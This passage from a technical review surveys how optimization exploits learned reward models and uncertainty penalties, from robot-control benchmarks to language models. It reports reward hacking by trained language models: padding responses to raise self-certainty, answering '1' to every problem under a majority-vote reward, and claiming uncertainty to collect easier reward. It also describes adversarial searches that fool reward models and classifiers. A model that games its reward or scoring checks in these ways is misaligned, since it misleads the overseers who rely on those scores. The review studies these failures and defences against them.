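| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One member's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the members' predicted spreads with the disagreement between their averages, did best. On Hopper it was as accurate on the exploitative rollouts as on the other logs, but on HalfCheetah its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61. Lu and colleagues conclude that the field needs estimates that better detect the errors that arise in training.

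A simple model shows how much such a fall could matter. Suppose the ranks of u and the true error are related as in a joint normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.82, u is below its median for about 1% of the largest tenth of errors. At 0.61, this rises to about 9%. An optimizer searching for large errors with low u would find them roughly ten times as often at the lower correlation, although u would still look informative on average.

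Prediction errors within a rollout tended to spike, and the predictions often became accurate again afterward. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each uncertainty estimate identified the largest errors. A random step from the worst 1% had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a random step from the rest about 93% of the time. This is good detection, but in the remaining comparisons, roughly 7%, the step with the larger error had the lower standard deviation.

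The estimates were worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs than large errors. The corresponding figure was 79% for the tenth of steps furthest from any logged example and 90% for the tenth with the largest errors. Lu and colleagues found that estimates can assign high certainty to states and actions far from the training data, and they suggest feature collapse as a possible cause. But high certainty far from the data is not always a mistake. In one Hopper rollout, the model predicted accurately at a point unlike anything in the log and made a large error at a point very close to logged examples. A useful uncertainty estimate should be low at the first point and high at the second, but measuring uncertainty by distance from the data would give the opposite result.

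None of the replayed policies had trained against a penalty. Like Zhang and colleagues' check of u on an unpenalized language model, the test therefore measures whether u detects ordinary exploitation, not whether a policy can exploit u itself. On HalfCheetah, the estimate became less accurate even though no policy had been optimized against it, which suggests that a policy optimized against it would have errors to exploit.

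Lu and colleagues also trained policies with penalties, and their results show that a badly chosen setting can look like a failure of the estimate. On the Hopper medium-expert log, MOPO scored only 24 in its original tests, while the unpenalized method it builds on scored 56. Those tests covered only the values 1 and 5 for λ and for the rollout length. Lu and colleagues kept the same kind of estimate but raised λ to 39, the rollout length to 43 steps and the ensemble size from 7 to 12 models. The score rose to 106, from 25 in their own reproduction of MOPO. If confident errors had caused the low score, a heavier weight on the same estimate would not have removed them. But the improvement cannot be attributed to λ alone, because three settings changed together.

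### Directions in which an ensemble agrees

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained policies against a penalty and identified a specific way it can fail. Their method uses an ensemble of N value functions instead of a dynamics model. Each value function predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The policy maximizes the lowest of the N predictions, which is roughly the same as maximizing their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple grows slowly with N, from about 1.5 for 10 members to 3.0 for 500.

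Suppose all members give the same value Q to an action a from the log, and let gⱼ be the gradient of member j's value at that action, meaning the direction and rate of its steepest increase. If the action moves a small distance k in a direction w, member j predicts

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k · (w · gⱼ).

The variance between members is therefore k² times the variance of w · gⱼ. If the gradients all have nearly the same component along w, the members' predictions for the new action barely differ, however wrong they are.

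An and colleagues turn this into a condition. Scale every gradient to length 1, and let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine similarity between any two of them, so that a small ε means that they all point in nearly the same direction. Then for at least one direction,

variance between members ≤ k² · ε · (N − 1)/(N · m),

where m is the number of dimensions of the action. When ε is close to zero, the penalty in that direction is too.

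Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and two ensemble members' predicted values have gradients (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) with respect to it. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Increasing the first number by 1 raises both predicted values by 0.995, so it adds no disagreement. Increasing the second by 1 raises one value by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The penalty therefore discourages only the second change, which offers no gain on average. More generally, when gradients of equal length point almost the same way, the members disagree very little along the gradients' average direction, which is the direction a policy follows to raise its score.

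To counter this, An and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the gradients apart at the logged actions:

η/(N − 1) · Σ gᵢ · gⱼ, summed over all pairs of different members,

where η sets its strength. Ideally they would raise the variance in the direction where it is lowest, but that is expensive to compute. Their term instead raises the total variance over all directions, which usually helps but could leave one direction with little disagreement.

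On the Hopper logs, the plain ensemble needed 200 to 500 members to reach its best performance, while EDAC, the version with the added term, needed fewer than 50. On the medium log, the plain ensemble scored 0.8 with 2 members and 100.3 with 500, and EDAC scored 101.6.

Those figures suggest, but do not prove, that a policy can exploit a small ensemble's agreement. Adding members also makes the penalty heavier, so the policy may have failed with 2 members simply because the penalty was too weak. EDAC's success with a tenth of the members counts against that explanation, because a smaller ensemble subtracts fewer standard deviations, at most about 2.3 with 50 members compared with 2.7 to 3.0 with 200 to 500. But EDAC pushes the gradients apart, which increases the standard deviation and so strengthens the penalty. An and colleagues also observed that policies did worse on the Hopper medium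 log when the gradients were closely aligned, as their explanation predicts.

### Failure without any model error

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes all these returns harder to interpret. It replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged, so the model had no errors and every uncertainty penalty was zero. If model error were the only problem, the policies should have improved. The table compares this setup with MOBILE, one of the best methods that use such a penalty.

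| Log | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

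The cause lies in how these methods learn values from short rollouts. After each imagined step from s to s′, training moves the value of s toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would take next. Learning one estimated value from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it works if training eventually corrects the value of s′ as well. But rollouts on these tasks often last only one to five steps. Some states are too far from the log for any policy to reach before the last step, so they supply values for other states and never receive a correction themselves. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. If the initial value of one is too high, the error spreads backward along the rollout, and the policy learns to head for that state.

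They confirmed this in a small two-dimensional world where the policy could move freely and the dynamics were exact. With rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Such states made up only 0.4% of the states encountered, but supplying their correct values fixed the problem completely.

The same thing appears to happen on D4RL. Without a penalty, estimated values on one Walker2d log grew beyond 10 billion. Values that large would require predicted rewards of about 100 million per step at γ = 0.99, but the model's predictions and the true rewards both averaged about 4 per step. Predicted and true rewards were also close on the HalfCheetah and Hopper logs that Sims and colleagues checked.

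They argue that uncertainty penalties work on these tasks largely by accident, because u tends to be high far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also lie. In support, they found that MOPO's penalty correlates with the disagreement of a value ensemble, which is high at edge-of-reach states, but the correlations are modest (0.27 to 0.49). The results of their own method are stronger evidence. It has no penalty on the dynamics model and takes the lowest value from an ensemble, as An and colleagues do. It roughly matched the best penalized methods with a learned model and still worked with the true dynamics, scoring 101.6 on the Hopper medium log, where the penalized method had dropped to 17.2.

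A policy can therefore score well even if the penalty detects few model errors, and score badly without exploiting any errors. This makes returns on Hopper and Walker2d weaker evidence for or against second-order Goodharting. Longer rollouts leave fewer states out of reach, which may explain part of the improvement that Lu and colleagues achieved with them.

Results on HalfCheetah, including MOPO's comparison with the true-error penalty, are less affected because using the true dynamics did little harm there on two of the three logs. The replay experiment is also less affected, because it compares u with the true error instead of relying on returns. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that model error could matter more elsewhere.

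### Policies trained to keep uncertainty low

Replaying penalized policies in the simulator would directly test whether they exploit u. If the true error on their rollouts rose during training while u stayed low, the policies would have found model errors that u did not detect. Lu and colleagues replayed only policies trained without a penalty, but their procedure would work equally well for penalized ones.

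*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer by making low uncertainty a separate objective. Its method trains a collection of policies on predicted return and on a score that rises as u falls, with a different balance for each policy. The policies then continue learning in the real environment. The policy trained with the most weight on low uncertainty achieved the highest return when the task stayed the same, but the one with the most weight on predicted return did best when the task changed.

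If low values of u had mostly been mistakes, the most cautious policy should have done badly on the unchanged task. Its success resembles the result on BigBench-Hard, where choosing the answer with the lowest u worked better than using the reward model. But the comparison is between returns, which don't show how closely u matched the true error once the policy had trained to lower it. Real experience could have corrected a policy's mistakes before they did much harm.

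### How far the parallel extends

The objection to uncertainty penalties applies to policies that control movement as well as those that generate text, because in both fields the score and the penalty come from the same fixed data. The drop in accuracy on exploitative HalfCheetah rollouts is also a reason for caution with language models, since it shows that an estimate can be accurate on data from other policies but less accurate on states that optimization has selected.

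The clearest difference between offline model-based reinforcement learning and the language model setting is the role of bootstrapped values. With a perfect reward model, best-of-N would return the best of the N answers and need no penalty. Offline model-based methods can fail even with a perfect dynamics model, because they also have to learn values for states beyond the end of a rollout. Reinforcement learning on language models often trains a value function too, but it usually generates complete responses and scores them at the end, so these states have no obvious counterpart. Results on Hopper and Walker2d may therefore make both the danger for language models and a penalty's effect on errors in the score look larger than they are.

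Rollouts of many steps can make the penalty harder or easier to exploit. A policy that depends on repeated model errors is penalized at every step, so it needs a low u each time, whereas an overrated answer needs it only once. But one confident error can also move the imagined robot into a much better state, from which accurate predictions bring high rewards for the rest of the rollout. This is possible because predictions can become accurate again after a spike in error, as Lu and colleagues observed.

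Continuous actions give the optimizer more precise control. An and colleagues' policies adjust each action by following the gradients of the value functions, so they can move directly in a direction on which the ensemble members agree. A language model chooses whole words and normally learns from the scores of sampled answers, without access to the reward model's gradient. Exact gradient alignment matters less there, but the policy can still exploit a habit that the members all reward. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all rewarded longer summaries, and the policy made its summaries longer.

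The data also make disagreement penalties better suited to simulated robots than to language models. MuJoCo logs record the exact result of each action, so a dynamics model's errors come mainly from missing examples and the limits of the network. Members of an ensemble often fill such gaps differently, so their disagreement helps show where the model is wrong. Human preference data also contain consistent biases that reward models learn in common, so a disagreement penalty that works on simulated robots may miss errors that matter for language models.

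## What happens when a confidence measure is optimized directly

Few of the experiments so far recorded whether u stayed accurate once a policy had a reason to lower it. Researchers in other areas have optimized a confidence measure itself, then checked the results against correct labels, known answers or laboratory tests. This is the extreme case of a penalized score. Dividing S by λ leaves its ranking of outputs unchanged, and

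S/λ = r̂/λ − u.

As λ grows, the learned reward matters less, until the optimizer only minimizes u. When Yu and colleagues selected answers by low u alone, accuracy fell only slightly by N = 512. The optimizers described below had an advantage over best-of-N because they could build on what they had already found.

### Classifier inputs that are wrong but look certain

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Such changes often raise the classifier's uncertainty, so high uncertainty seems like a good warning sign. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds reject adversarial examples in many settings.

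A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues targeted the uncertainty as well as the label in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018). They used Gaussian process classifiers on five small tasks, such as detecting spam and telling a handwritten 3 from an 8. For each input, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier wrong, at least 95% confident, and no more uncertain than it had been about the original. They found one every time, although the confidence often reached only about 94.8%.

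Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra change to the input. Adding the limit on uncertainty raised the average size of the change from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3 versus 8 and left it at 0.053 for 1 versus 9. For spam it rose from 0.006 to 0.008, well within the variation between inputs. If outputs of a language model behaved the same way, a policy that had found an overrated answer could easily find a similar one with a low u.

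The altered inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks, a different type of model that the researchers had not optimized against. These networks often had low uncertainty when they were wrong, so their uncertainty was not a reliable warning of errors. It was a useful warning under a standard attack that ignored uncertainty, because it was generally high when the networks were wrong.

These models were small, and the researchers fitted the Gaussian processes on only 750 examples. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) found a similar weakness in large image classifiers. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, so that a classifier became more confident when wrong and less confident when right. The changes didn't affect its predictions, so its accuracy stayed the same.

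To measure the damage, they ranked predictions by confidence and averaged the error rate over every cut-off, from keeping only the most confident predictions to keeping them all. A random ranking gives a score equal to the classifier's overall error rate, and a useful ranking gives a lower one. The table shows the effect of changing each color value by at most 5% of its range.

| Classifier | Overall error rate | Average error before | Average error after |
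|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, changes computed from other architectures | 22.4% | 6.4% | 29.1% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, changes computed from other ResNet50 networks | 22.4% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

In every case, confidence ended up worse than a random ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv did this using only the classifiers' predicted labels and the gradients of substitute models. With full access to EfficientNet-B0 and changes a tenth as large, the average error reached 55.3%, close to the worst possible value of about 55.8% for a classifier of that accuracy. Ensembles resisted better than single networks, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones, but standard adversarial training gave little protection.

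These results support the concern about shared error, because changes computed on one set of models also misled others. They are less informative about how quickly a policy would find such errors. Someone attacking an image classifier can follow gradients and adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, which a language policy normally can't do. Galil and El-Yaniv also used the true labels to decide which predictions to make more confident. A policy doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, so it would tend to lower u for good and bad answers alike.

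### Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained language models on math problems without using the correct answers. The only reward was self-certainty, a measure of how strongly a model favors some next words over others:

self-certainty(y | x) = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ).

Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response, pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, and U gives every token the same probability. The measure is zero if the model gives all tokens the same probability, and it grows as the model gives more of them a probability near zero.

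Training a 3-billion-parameter model to optimize its self-certainty raised its MATH-500 score from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained on correct answers. After training, self-certainty was still higher on the model's correct answers than on its incorrect ones, so it was still of some use as a confidence measure.

In that experiment the policy scored itself, so the scorer changed with every update. The researchers also tried using a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. After about 100 updates with this scorer, the policy learned to answer the problem and then append another problem that was already solved. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy on validation problems collapsed. The policy that scored itself remained stable over the same number of updates.

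The trick probably worked because self-certainty is an average over the whole response, so adding predictable text raises it. If a 300-token answer averages 15 and the policy adds 300 tokens of familiar text that average 25, the new average is 20, although the answer is no better.

However, letting the policy score itself was not a reliable solution. When Zhao and colleagues applied their original settings to larger models, training collapsed almost immediately. The 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the given problem and then move on to an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem prevented the collapse.

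Accuracy also depended on how the researchers optimized self-certainty. In the main experiments, they scored several responses to the same problem by self-certainty and reinforced the higher-scoring ones. When they instead followed the gradient of self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A policy without such a gradient would probably exploit an uncertainty estimate more slowly.

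*Co-rewarding* (2025) also describes failures of self-scoring. Under both self-certainty and a related reward for low entropy, the model collapsed, putting nearly all its probability on a small set of tokens. A policy that scores itself can raise its certainty by making its text more predictable, without necessarily making it more accurate. A policy can't change a separate, frozen estimator of u, so to exploit it, the policy has to find text that the estimator already misjudges.

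### Language models rewarded for agreement

Agreement among a model's answers is another common measure of confidence. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each math problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Training on about 17,400 difficult problems at first roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competition tests. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Then the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, and accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols followed by the final answer 1, so it could solve only problems whose answer was 1.

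*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a subtler collapse in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. After 846 steps, the model gave 0 as its final answer to a question about dissolving sugar and another about a spinning wheel. Both times, it had worked out the correct answer in its reasoning before writing 0, and it received full reward.

The reward explains both collapses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training makes a policy converge on the answer it already finds most likely. Training therefore tends to favor the right answer if the model gives it 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, but tends to reinforce the mistake if those percentages are reversed. An even simpler way for a policy to make its answers agree is to give the same answer to every problem, because this works on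 problems the model can't solve.

Rewarding agreement was harmful mainly when the model could earn more reward by making its answers agree than by solving problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes through the easiest third of their problems, where the average agreement reward quickly reached about 0.9. When they trained the model on a test of only 30 problems, it soon settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so the reward for that problem no longer changes the model.

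Agreement can stop measuring accuracy even without an obvious collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the most common answer with training it on the correct one. Agreement rose much faster with training on the most common answer, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Why freezing the scorer had opposite effects

Shafayat and colleagues also tested a frozen version of their reward. Before training, they recorded the starting model's most common answer to each problem, then rewarded the policy for matching it. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the original method's. Freezing the scorer had the opposite effect for self-certainty.

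| Source of the reward | Frozen | Changes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Zhao and colleagues) | Policy exploits it after about 100 steps | Stable in the direct comparison, but collapses under some other settings |
| Most common answer (Shafayat and colleagues) | Stable | Collapses on difficult problems after about 400 to 600 steps |

The difference probably comes from what the researchers froze. The frozen self-certainty scorer scores any text, so the policy can search for text that gets too high a score. The recorded answers are a fixed list, so the policy earns the reward only by giving the listed answer, and adding strange or irrelevant text does not help. Some listed answers are wrong, and the policy may learn them, but it cannot add new errors to the list.

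Of the experiments here, the one in which the policy exploited the scorer is the closest match to an uncertainty penalty on a language model, because an uncertainty estimate for a reward model is also usually a frozen function that scores any text.

Updating the estimate during training could remove errors the policy has found, but only if the update adds information the policy does not control. For instance, a method that treated all the policy's recent outputs as familiar would lower u on the outputs the policy had learned to exploit. Rewards for agreement have a similar problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes safeguards that take effect when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. These safeguards make the model less likely to reinforce its mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

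### Proteins designed for a confident prediction

Biologists have tested in the laboratory what happens when a confidence measure is optimized. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable the prediction is. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky and colleagues (2022) used it to design new proteins. A computer search started from a random sequence and repeatedly changed it to raise a score that combined AlphaFold's confidence with a measure of symmetry.

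The researchers chose 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on two confidence measures, each with a maximum of 1, and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per liter of culture. A few were slightly soluble, but none of these both formed the intended assembly and had a measured structure consistent with the design.

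Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold by finding physically unrealistic sequences whose structures AlphaFold still predicted confidently, so they kept the designed shapes and discarded the sequences. They then used ProteinMPNN, a separate network introduced in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022), to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and used AlphaFold only to check them. The original search had run AlphaFold hundreds of times per design, so the new procedure gave far less opportunity for overfitting.

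Overfitting may not fully explain the failed experiments. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, not whether bacteria can make it in soluble form, so a design could fail even if its predicted shape was correct. But the slightly soluble designs also failed structural checks, which suggests that many of the predictions were wrong.

AlphaFold's confidence scores can still be useful. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that researchers designing proteins that bind to a target raised their success rate between eightfold and thirtyfold by keeping only designs for which AlphaFold predicted a small error. They used the score to filter designs from another method, not as the objective of a search.

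Optimizing a structure predictor does not always fail so badly. An earlier group searched for sequences that gave sharp predictions from a different network, trRosetta. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review, reports that 62 of the 129 proteins the group tested were soluble and had the predicted kind of structure.

The AlphaFold case shows that exploitation does not require gradients of the score. The search made random changes and used only the scores, as a language policy does in reinforcement learning. But it began with random sequences, which are unlike the natural proteins that AlphaFold learned from, and no KL penalty kept it near familiar ones. A language policy begins with fairly ordinary text, so it may have to move much further before it finds comparable errors.

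### When confidence is only part of the objective

A penalized policy also needs a high r̂, which may rule out some of these exploits. A few random words followed by "1" would probably get a low r̂, so the policy would gain little from making u low on such text. To exploit S, it has to find confident errors, where r̂ is too high and u is low.

Zhao and colleagues gave self-certainty and correct answers equal weight in training. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.2%, between the 61.2% from self-certainty alone and the 63.6% from correct answers alone. The combination caused little harm, but this result may make an uncertainty penalty look safer than it is, because correct answers are a reliable signal, while a learned reward can also be exploited by the policy.

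An objective with a reliable component can still fail if the other component is easier to satisfy. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and a fixed amount for saying it was uncertain. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which initially solved about 19% of their math test problems. When saying it was uncertain earned 0.5 points or more, the model learned to say so on 100% of the training problems. Qwen3-8B, which initially solved about 75% of the test problems, almost never did.

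Llama's behavior was partly a sensible response to the scoring, because a guess with a 19% chance of being right earns only 0.19 points on average. But the model also gave up on problems it could have solved. It originally solved 45.8% of the problems in MATH-500. When claiming uncertainty earned 0.8 points, a score that combines reliability with the number of problems solved fell from 45.8 to 12.7. The model gained by claiming uncertainty, whereas a policy that exploits an uncertainty penalty gains by hiding it. Still, the model raised its total reward through the part that was easier to raise, and a policy trained on S can do the same.

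Together, these cases show that optimization can exploit a learned confidence measure, even one that is informative on ordinary outputs. It is still unknown how often a policy trained on r̂ − λu will do this, because none of these experiments shows how often a learned reward and its uncertainty estimate are wrong about the same output.

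## Making the estimate harder to exploit

Pretraining ensemble members separately and diversifying their gradients, both described earlier, make the members more likely to disagree where their scores are wrong. Other remedies change the features used to estimate uncertainty, add overrated outputs to the training data, or train the reward model to give low scores to outputs the policy is likely to produce.

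### Features that keep different inputs apart

Feature collapse hides an unfamiliar output by giving it the features of a familiar one. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to counter this. SNGP constrains the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier so that they cannot squeeze different inputs together, and it replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples.

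The constraint suits networks in which each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalization limits how far g can stretch the difference between two inputs. If it stretches the difference by at most a factor c, with c below 1, the corrections can cancel at most that share of it, so

distance between outputs ≥ (1 − c) · distance between inputs.

Two different inputs therefore never receive identical features. But after L layers, the guaranteed share of the original distance is only (1 − c)^L, or about 0.02% with c = 0.5 and 12 layers. Only experiments can show whether the remaining distance is large enough to raise u. The image classifier that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained with distance-preserving constraints did well on this test, although its different architecture may explain part of the gain. SNGP also takes less compute than an ensemble, because it needs only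 one network and one pass per input.

A longer paper on the same method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), contrasts distance from the training data with the more traditional measure, distance from the boundary between classes. In a reward model, a distance-aware uncertainty estimate should stay high far from the training data, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that ensemble members are too confident.

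For text, however, the distance between two inputs is a poor guide to the difference in their quality. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong while leaving the input almost the same, whereas a paraphrase changes the input a lot but not its quality. Distance-aware features can expose confident errors on answers that look unlike the training data, but they do little to catch a small flaw in a familiar-looking answer or a habit, such as padding, that is already common in the training data.

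### A compressed feature space

InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, discards information instead of preserving it. Its training looks for a feature vector s that predicts which response people preferred and records as little else as possible:

maximize I(s; preference) − β · I(s; text | preference).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how strongly the features are compressed. In practice, the network produces a mean and a variance for each feature, then adds random noise with that variance. Training also penalizes features whose distribution differs from a standard normal, so keeping a feature distinct lowers the total loss only if the feature improves preference predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

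The matching penalty, called IBL, is the Mahalanobis distance between a response's features and those of the starting policy's responses:

u = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's features. To check this measure, the researchers asked GPT-4 to identify exploitative responses, such as overcautious, irrelevant or repetitive ones. Across four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, those responses lay much further from the starting policy's than normal responses did. The pattern appeared only in InfoRM's feature space. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers were not reliably bad.

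GPT-4 also compared the trained policies. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Llama 2 7B trained with InfoRM and IBL.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 – 24.1 – 9.6 | 42.8 – 41.1 – 16.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 50.3 – 33.8 – 15.9 | 56.5 – 32.7 – 10.8 |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 – 47.6 – 24.2 | 39.2 – 44.5 – 16.3 |
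| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 – 30.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 45.8 – 24.2 |

The comparison with the ensemble is the most relevant, because that policy trained on the kind of penalized score that Coste and colleagues used. InfoRM with IBL won at least three times as often as it lost. Adding IBL to InfoRM made little difference to helpfulness but more to harmlessness, which still declined late in training with InfoRM alone. On the harmlessness prompts with another model, Qwen2.5 7B, InfoRM without a penalty lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, by 37.8% to 29.7%.

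Compression seems to remove errors that come from patterns specific to the training data. For Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test with unfamiliar comparisons, from 64.9% to 68.7%, while accuracy on familiar comparisons barely changed. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, which is encouraging because every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded long answers, among other habits.

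The evidence is weakened by its reliance on GPT-4, which both labeled the exploitative responses and judged the policies, with no gold score or human check. The researchers also report that few responses were outliers under IBL. But IBL trains the policy to keep down the same distance that identifies outliers, so a policy that successfully exploited the penalty would also produce few of them. GPT-4's ratings during training are more informative, and they showed no marked late decline with IBL.

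Compression is also a deliberate form of feature collapse. If annotators never checked whether the citations in an answer were real, that feature would not predict their choices. The bottleneck would tend to discard it, and then neither r̂ nor u could respond to an invented citation. Compression would still keep a misleading feature that predicts preferences, unless other features made it redundant. An engineer choosing between the two approaches has to weigh the risk that distance-preserving features may penalize harmless novelty against the risk that compressed features may miss harmful novelty.

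### Training on outputs that another model rejects

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between reward models to find new training examples instead of subtracting it from the score. One reason not to subtract it is that, in a test on ordinary responses, disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with the score from a gold reward model. On responses from a policy trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. High disagreement usually indicated a bad response, but small differences in disagreement were mostly noise.

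Their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model R₁ scores above the starting policy's average and a second model R₂ scores as low as possible. The policy's reward is R₁ − λR₂, with λ between 8 and 12.
2. Keep the responses on which the gap between the models is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
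3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that R₁ scores well, and mark the ordinary response as the better of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

Nobody has to label the new pairs. The heavy weight on R₂ was essential, because equal weights cut the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%. Plain disagreement can also be high when both models score a response highly and differ only on how highly.

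The search worked even on large, highly ranked reward models. Human judges examined 50 pairs of responses for each model. They agreed that the response the reward model scored higher was worse 100% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model rewarded responses that merely repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, partly because the search looks for responses that a second model rejects.

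After two rounds of retraining, the same attack no longer succeeded. With human preference data, policies trained on the new reward model stayed above their starting quality, as rated by other models, for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the synthetic test, the main benefit was a smaller decline after the gold score peaked, since the peak itself rose only slightly. Adv-RM did at least as well in that test as using an ensemble's mean, or its mean minus the standard deviation, as the reward. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, probably because the pairs were too alike. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

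Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a response that every reward model overrates. The adversarial policy's reward is R₁ − λR₂, which is low when R₂ also gives a bad response a high score, so training steers the search away from shared errors. Adv-RM therefore removes individual errors but leaves the shared ones. A disagreement penalty added afterward would have fewer errors left to detect.

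### Lowering scores on the policy's own outputs

Some methods drop the separate uncertainty estimate. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) does so in offline model-based reinforcement learning, where earlier methods assumed access to a reliable upper bound on the dynamics model's error. The paper argues that no such bound is available in practice, because uncertainty estimation with deep networks "can be difficult and unreliable", and that offline learning does not need one.

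COMBO instead changes how the value function learns. In each round, the current policy generates rollouts in the dynamics model. Training then lowers the predicted values of the states and actions in those rollouts and raises the values of the ones in the log, while keeping all values consistent with the rewards:

minimize β · (average Q on rollouts − average Q on the log) + ½ · average squared prediction error.

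Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applied the same idea to design problems such as finding protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials. Their model learns from past experiments to predict the quality of a design. During training, they take known designs, change them in 50 small steps that each raise the predicted quality, and lower the model's predictions for the changed designs.

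A short calculation, which is not from either paper, shows what this kind of training does. Suppose that the network could set the score of each output x separately. Let p(x) be the output's frequency in the data, m(x) its frequency in the search and α the weight of the extra term. The best score is then

f(x) = observed value − α · (m(x)/p(x) − 1).

An output that is three times as common in the search as in the data loses 2α, and one that is equally common in both loses nothing. The training thus creates an uncertainty penalty without computing u. If training and search alternate, as in COMBO, the penalty also changes with the policy. When the policy finds an overlooked error and repeats it, the error becomes more common in the search, which increases the deduction.

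But the deduction depends on how unusual an output is, not on whether its score is wrong, so good new outputs lose points too. Real networks also cannot set each score separately. If the score is a linear function of the features φ, the extra term equals

α · θᵀ(average φ in the search − average φ in the data).

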